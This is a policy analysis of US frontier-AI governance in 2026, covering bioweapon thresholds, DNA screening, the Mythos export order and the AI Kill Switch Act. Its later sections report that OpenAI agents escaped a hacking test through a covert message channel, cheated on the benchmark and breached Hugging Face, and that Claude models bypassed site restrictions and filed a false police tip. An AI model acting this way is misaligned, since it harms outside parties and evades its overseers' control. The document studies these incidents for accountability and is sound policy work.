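One exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. This matters because CB-2 is roughly about whether a model can replace a specialist. Anthropic's conclusion is defensible, since a plan to defend a crop is a long way from a working weapon and the specialists noticed a problem that the model had missed, but it does not follow from the scores alone.

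In November 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the evidence, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

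### Safeguards and their cost to biologists

Anthropic does not expect to keep such knowledge out of its best model, so it controls who has access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification program. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

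Blocking that much biology obstructs a lot of legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, the company says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the changes help people such as vaccine researchers without helping attackers, but most of the people who could check that claim work at Anthropic.

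### The developer judges its own model

Critics object that Anthropic writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own product has crossed it. If the company decides that it has, it would have to add safeguards or delay the release. Even Mowshowitz, who agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2, asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

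Anthropic can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and it may well be one, but the new wording reads more like a higher bar than a lower one. It also matters which wording applies. Anthropic wrote that the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 was much less clear than before and that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

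The reply is that outsiders lack the data to do better. Anthropic's testers can use versions of a model without its safety training and read everything the experts produced with it. Publishing that material could help someone build a weapon, which is a good reason for some secrecy. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has redactions, and when MCNAIR reviewed the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 from outside, it could assess only the public evidence.

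This reply explains why a stranger should not make the decision from a summary, but not why the developer should make it alone. A government could give a qualified assessor the same access under secrecy rules. Outsiders already do some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and a company called Frontier Design, which had also run the crop exercise, all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. These groups can inform the developer's decision but do not make it.

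There is some evidence that Anthropic acted in good faith, since it applied CB-1 protections when it was unsure and expanded safeguards to models it placed below CB-2. But legislators have to plan for a developer that would do neither. Independent assessment would not fix everything either, because an outside assessor would face the same shortage of current laboratory trials, and a model that recognizes a test may not show its full ability.

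### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments can also intervene when someone orders DNA, which does not depend on any AI developer. Most laboratories order long pieces of DNA from specialized companies, which make them to a requested sequence and ship them. Someone who wanted to build a virus from a digital design would probably need such a supplier.

A careful supplier uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and its staff verify the customer's identity and check that they have a legitimate reason to order. If the software finds a match, a biologist looks at the order and may ask questions or refuse it. The supplier might well send a university virology group with the right permits a sequence that it would not send to a private address.

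These checks work the same way whatever model the customer used. A frontier law could not easily stop someone from using a downloaded model with its safeguards removed, but the supplier would still see that person's order.

US companies have mostly screened DNA orders voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common screening protocol, and the Department of Health and Human Services has published voluntary guidance since 2010. Federal law restricts who may possess dozens of dangerous pathogens and toxins, but it generally does not require sellers to check whether an order contains part of one. Screening takes staff time and annoys customers, so a company that skips it can charge less and deliver faster than its rivals.

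In 2024 the Biden White House tried to change this through grant conditions, which did not require a new statute. Its framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attested that they screened orders. This gave suppliers a strong commercial reason to comply, because federally funded laboratories are important customers. The framework did not cover private buyers who used suppliers with no interest in federal business. The government also relied largely on the suppliers' own word that they were screening.

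Voluntary screening has performed poorly in at least one test. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers had disguised their orders, so the test measured how well screening stops a determined buyer, who is the main concern here, rather than a careless one.

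AI also makes the matching harder. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that protein-design models could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening software often missed. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats will always be weakest against new ones, and CB-2 is meant to detect help with novel weapons.

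Chatbots seem less capable of this so far. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA orders that would pass screening and still assemble into a virus, and the model met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

### The May 2025 order and the Senate bill

President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025, on the safety of biological research gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The new version was to make screening "verifiable" and to include penalties. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal life-science funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, and for a legislative proposal if the government lacked the authority to carry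 it out.

The order promised stricter enforcement but kept the link to federal funding, and it put no direct duty on private sales. The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025 without a new framework. Meanwhile, the status of the old one was unresolved, which left suppliers and laboratories unsure what they had to do.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would go further by directing the Commerce Department to write rules requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers, whoever is paying for the research. The department would also test whether sellers comply, and violators would face civil penalties. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in early 2026. Like the PROACTIV bill on training data, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.

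The bill answers most of the five questions about enforceability more clearly than Anthropic's framework does. A sale triggers the duty, the Commerce Department sets the standard and checks that sellers meet it, and sellers that violate it face penalties. A seller can also stop a dangerous transaction by refusing to ship. The bill's weak point is its reach, because a buyer might turn to a foreign supplier or a benchtop machine that prints DNA. Rules for the machines' makers can reduce the risk from printing, but other countries must act to address foreign suppliers. The European Commission proposed its own screening requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

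### Nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no private person can buy and few governments can make. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian holders of such material, and the Atomic Energy Act makes weapon-design information secret by default, even if someone outside government works it out. A chatbot cannot supply the material, so AI probably adds less danger here than in biology, at least from lone attackers. It might be more useful to a government or a well-funded group with access to the material.

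Secrecy makes it unusually hard for a company to test its models for nuclear knowledge. Its staff may not legally know which details are sensitive, so they cannot tell whether a model's answer is harmless or a serious leak. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Government experts probed Claude models and gave the company a list of warning signs, which it used to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about topics such as nuclear power or nuclear medicine. In August 2025 the company announced that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on Claude traffic.

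Radioactive material for a "dirty bomb," which spreads contamination without a nuclear explosion, is easier to find because hospitals and industry use it. Federal and state regulators license the users, but government auditors reported in 2022 that they had obtained material with forged licenses. Radiological weapons are also the only field in which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift before the developer retrained its model. Better license checks would help against any attacker, whether or not they use AI.

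Chemical weapons are the hardest to control through their ingredients, because many of these have everyday industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons and requires declarations and inspections for the most dangerous chemicals. A US program that made chemical plants secure their most dangerous stocks lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it. Because the ingredients are common and the checks on who holds them are weaker, attackers are more likely to be stopped by a lack of knowledge, so a rule about AI models could add more here than it would for nuclear weapons.

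In all three fields, an AI rule could add a duty on the developer. Existing law can keep someone from obtaining uranium and can imprison him for making nerve gas, but it does not generally require a company to find out whether its model would help him. The nuclear classifier exists because one developer chose to build it with one agency. A federal testing requirement could make every frontier developer test its models with the same government experts and fix the problems they find. It could also bring chemical and radiological tests up to the standard of the biological ones, which receive most of the attention.

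## Cyberattacks: the Mythos models, voluntary review and the June 2026 export order

An attacker can run code as soon as a model has written it, whereas a chatbot's advice about a biological virus is of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. Defenders need the same skill to find flaws and fix them. A government worried about this ability therefore has to consider who should have it and when. In 2026 the US government tried to influence this through several measures, some voluntary and one backed by the threat of prosecution.

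### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). More than 40 partners got access for defensive work under Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not originally trained the model for security. Other developers could presumably reach the same ability without aiming for it.

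The restriction was meant to give defenders time to fix flaws. After a partner learns of a flaw, someone has to write and distribute a fix, and every user has to install it. An attacker with an equally good model needs only one machine whose owner has not installed the fix. Anthropic decided on the restriction itself, and no federal law required it.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The federal government already had a way to test unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. On May 5 the department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms.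 By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

These agreements give CAISI access to models and let it tell the developer and other officials what it finds, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. The public may learn little about the findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

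CAISI also has no authorizing statute, so it depends on the support of the administration in office. According to Tom's Hardware, one director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days, and White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

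### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The pause was due to an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a three-step voluntary review.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for intercepting foreign communications and protecting US ones, decides this with a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
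2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The public launch may come later still.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The designation depends only on a model's cyber ability. As worded, the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave dangerous help with a pathogen.

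Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency, the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA knows more than most agencies about how serious attacks work, but it also hacks foreign targets, so it may value an early look at a model for reasons other than public safety. The order does not mention CAISI, but it provides for consulting the Commerce Department through the head of NIST, which houses CAISI.

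The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release, and it sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service identified three potential gaps: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

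The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find vulnerabilities, confirm them and coordinate repairs. This could help even against models that nobody submits for review, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

### The June 12 order

On June 9, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.2 versions. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

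The administration heard about the report and tried to get Anthropic to pause the models. When that failed, it turned to export controls, according to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. The letter also threatened prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

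Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He also said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company wrote that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

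Anthropic later tested that claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because its product was off the market, but the results are specific enough for someone else to check. The government's claim was much harder to assess because Commerce's letter gave no details of its concern.

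Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks.

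By then Anthropic had committed to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier work, but the commitments went further than an executive order issued ten days before the letter, which had made participation optional.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

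Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

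The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

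A more basic difficulty is that export law covers things that leave the country or that someone releases to a foreigner. People who use Fable send it a question and get an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. Lawyers have considered three things that might count as the export.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Foreign employees with access to the weights | Customers never receive the weights |
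| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive controlled information | The letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers |

The first theory is the strongest, but it would not have restricted Fable's customers. To justify the order as written, Commerce probably needed the second. It could argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Since the possibility of copying does not seem to bring compiled software under those rules, it is hard to see why it should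 bring a chatbot under them.

Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework plausible on its face, mainly because the definition of technology is broad enough that it might cover some of a model's answers. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

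### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was unavailable, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

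OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview and told the government who was taking part. DW reports that the company objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default". OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9.

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that such decisions belong entirely to the companies (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This accurately describes the executive order. But OpenAI received its request thirteen days after Commerce had forced a competitor's best models off the market, and the company could reasonably have wondered what would happen if it said no.

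### The case for acting quickly

There is a serious argument for the government's June order. If a jailbreak did give the public an ability that Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders, attackers could start using it the same day, while repairs would take weeks. A public hearing would also have advertised the technique. The government can lift a suspension that proves unnecessary, but it cannot undo the theft of a hospital's records. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

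Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also acknowledged that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

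The need for speed explains why a hearing might have to wait until after the order, but not why Anthropic had no written reasons to answer once the models were off. If the officials' account of the earlier request is right, the company had some warning, but it says the government gave it only verbal evidence. Freifeld (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Many of the people the order was supposed to help therefore thought it was a mistake.

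A published standard would also have helped the government answer suspicions about its motives. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and on what criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). These were the right questions to ask if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct.

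Five Democratic senators sent a broader letter on August 4, described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns and said it should be able to act quickly. They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified response within 30 days. The questions included how a company would get notice, present technical evidence and appeal, how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and what legal authority officials rely on when they informally tell a company to change a model.

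The senators worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, and that during the Hugging Face break-in, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The Hugging Face case is better evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it concerns safeguards that refuse too much rather than unpredictable restrictions. Government pressure could make that problem worse, as Fable's extra false alarms show.

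### The unpublished framework

The review framework was due by August 1. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on August 3 that it had been ready on time. The next day, sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

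CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, a week after the senators' deadline. By then a coalition from the left and right was also calling for publication. Kessler's testimony in July had answered a few of the senators' questions, such as whether other departments had to approve the letter, but not how a company could appeal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the preview had mostly left out open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can design its next model around them, which gives it an advantage over small companies that have to guess what the rules are.

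Some of the secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the questions might reveal how the NSA attacks computers. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a different defense. It argues that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the framework mostly gives the government a head start on new capabilities. That is a good reason to keep the findings private, but a weaker one for hiding who must submit what or how long the government has to decide.

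Export regulators have long published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their own methods of assessment secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests doing the same for AI, with a public threshold based on computing power or capability and classified tests. The threshold would need frequent updates, but a developer could at least tell whether the review applied to it.

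The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra checks would add time and expense, but these centers already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money.

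### Known flaws and ordinary defenses

A review of the strongest new models addresses only part of the danger. In a forecast running to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on computer security, expected AI to help attackers exploit known flaws, increasing attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In advice on frontier models, relayed in NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the NCSC warned that attackers can now find and use weaknesses faster and with less effort, and urged organizations to strengthen their security immediately.

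An attacker who once had time to try exploiting a known flaw at only a few companies could have an AI agent try it at thousands. The agent might run on a cheap open model or on illicitly resold access to a commercial one. Each company can protect itself by installing the fix, whatever model the attacker uses.

The American review would do little to stop many attacks of this kind. Semafor, citing people familiar with the review whom Politico interviewed, reports that it covers only the top models from US developers and leaves out cheaper software. A letter telling a company to switch off access also can't stop someone from using an open model they have already downloaded. Resold accounts are a better target, because a developer can look for them and close them.

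The worry about Mythos is still reasonable. Installing fixes only protects against flaws that someone has already repaired, and Mythos is unusual because it finds flaws that nobody knew about. The NCSC forecast that the most significant change would come from AI that helps people discover flaws and write code to exploit them. Restricting the strongest models gives defenders time to repair new flaws, while money for patching, including through the Treasury's clearinghouse, helps against old ones.

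### Is the review still voluntary?

The review is legally voluntary. The June order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license, and no federal statute has replaced it. But refusing has become risky in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's path. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the result a de facto licensing regime that officials improvised from powers Congress designed for other purposes.

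The June episode showed that the federal government can stop a frontier model within hours, which settles one of the five questions about enforceability. But on June 11 a developer could not have looked up which discovery would lead to an order, what standard its safeguards had to meet or how it could get the model back. The threat of an order therefore gives developers little guidance on how to behave. A fine works in the earlier example of the $50 million precaution because the firm knows what it has to buy to avoid one. A developer that doesn't know the standard may block too many harmless requests or concentrate on staying friendly with officials, and neither does much to stop cyberattacks.

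Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act would create emergency orders of that kind, but Congress has not passed it.

The White House has added more voluntary commitments. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page Accord, which Trump described as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, so the Accord is broader than the June order. The Accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

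On December 3, officials met the Accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that missed these deadlines would not be breaking the law.

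## Loss of control: the Hugging Face break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

The June export order and the voluntary review aimed to keep a dangerous skill away from human attackers, but in July 2026 the attackers were AI agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. Two members of Congress soon introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a developer to shut down a model. However, the bill's definition of an incident leaves out events during testing.

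### The break-in and who noticed it

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these unsolved problems exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, got onto the internet and looked for the answers at Hugging Face. Most of the agents already had the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they wrongly assumed that the grading also checked their method, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

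OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that OpenAI had just made generally available, played a smaller part. METR counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

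The dates below come from OpenAI's accounts and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message channel and notices unauthorized internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service and takes it offline |
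| July 7–8 | Hacking tests resume, and agents are soon back on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation there |
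| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. Its later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended, while investigating an alert about its own network.

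OpenAI went public two days after that alert, which is quick, but there had been a longer delay before it. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance of the message channel, which another team had seen in May. The people who could have stopped the tests lacked information that the company already had.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, to review the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period covers the break-in but not the warning signs in May and June or the discovery on July 5. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms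 and beyond* (2026).

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked the hacking test entirely on July 20. By July 23 staff had reported that all work on the prototype's model family was shut down, but on July 29 the company found and stopped one more version. It has since locked away the family's weights, restricted internet access from its research systems and begun running risky model code in stronger isolation.

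OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of what models do and of the reasoning they write out as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it refined the monitoring techniques with hindsight about this incident, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one. The new rule on pausing may matter more, because on June 27 the responders had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but still let the test run.

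### Anthropic's reports

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On July 30 it disclosed that it had reviewed its own hacking tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)).

A second report, on October 9, covered less dramatic behavior on ordinary websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic called most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, it submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting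 them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, began changing its training and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The case in the headline began on July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there, posing as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

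Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days that passed before it told the police.

This was partly a failure of instructions. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Although the police would have had the same false witness whatever the cause, this is a weaker example of loss of control than the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents got around barriers that OpenAI had built to contain them.

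### Why a duty that begins at release comes too late

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the break-in, so a duty that began at public release would not have applied to it. Such a duty might have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents in the test ran without the public version's safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds more generally, a model may be most dangerous before release, while testers have its safeguards switched off.

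The review under the June executive order has a similar gap. It takes place before release, so developers have little reason to submit a model they do not plan to release.

A rule for internal work would need an earlier trigger, such as the start of training or a dangerous result in a test. But developers remove safeguards to learn the worst that a model can do, and if every alarming result brought in a regulator, they would have a reason to test less. That is a good reason to exempt whatever stays inside a sealed test, but a poor one for ignoring an attack on a company that never agreed to take part.

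### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) does not clearly draw that distinction. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for it. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

The bill would give most of the work to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. A company would be covered if it met three conditions:

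- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The department would update these definitions every year. The bill would exempt personal, academic and other non-commercial uses. It also would not cover a laboratory that had trained a very capable model but not yet sold anything, however dangerous its tests were.

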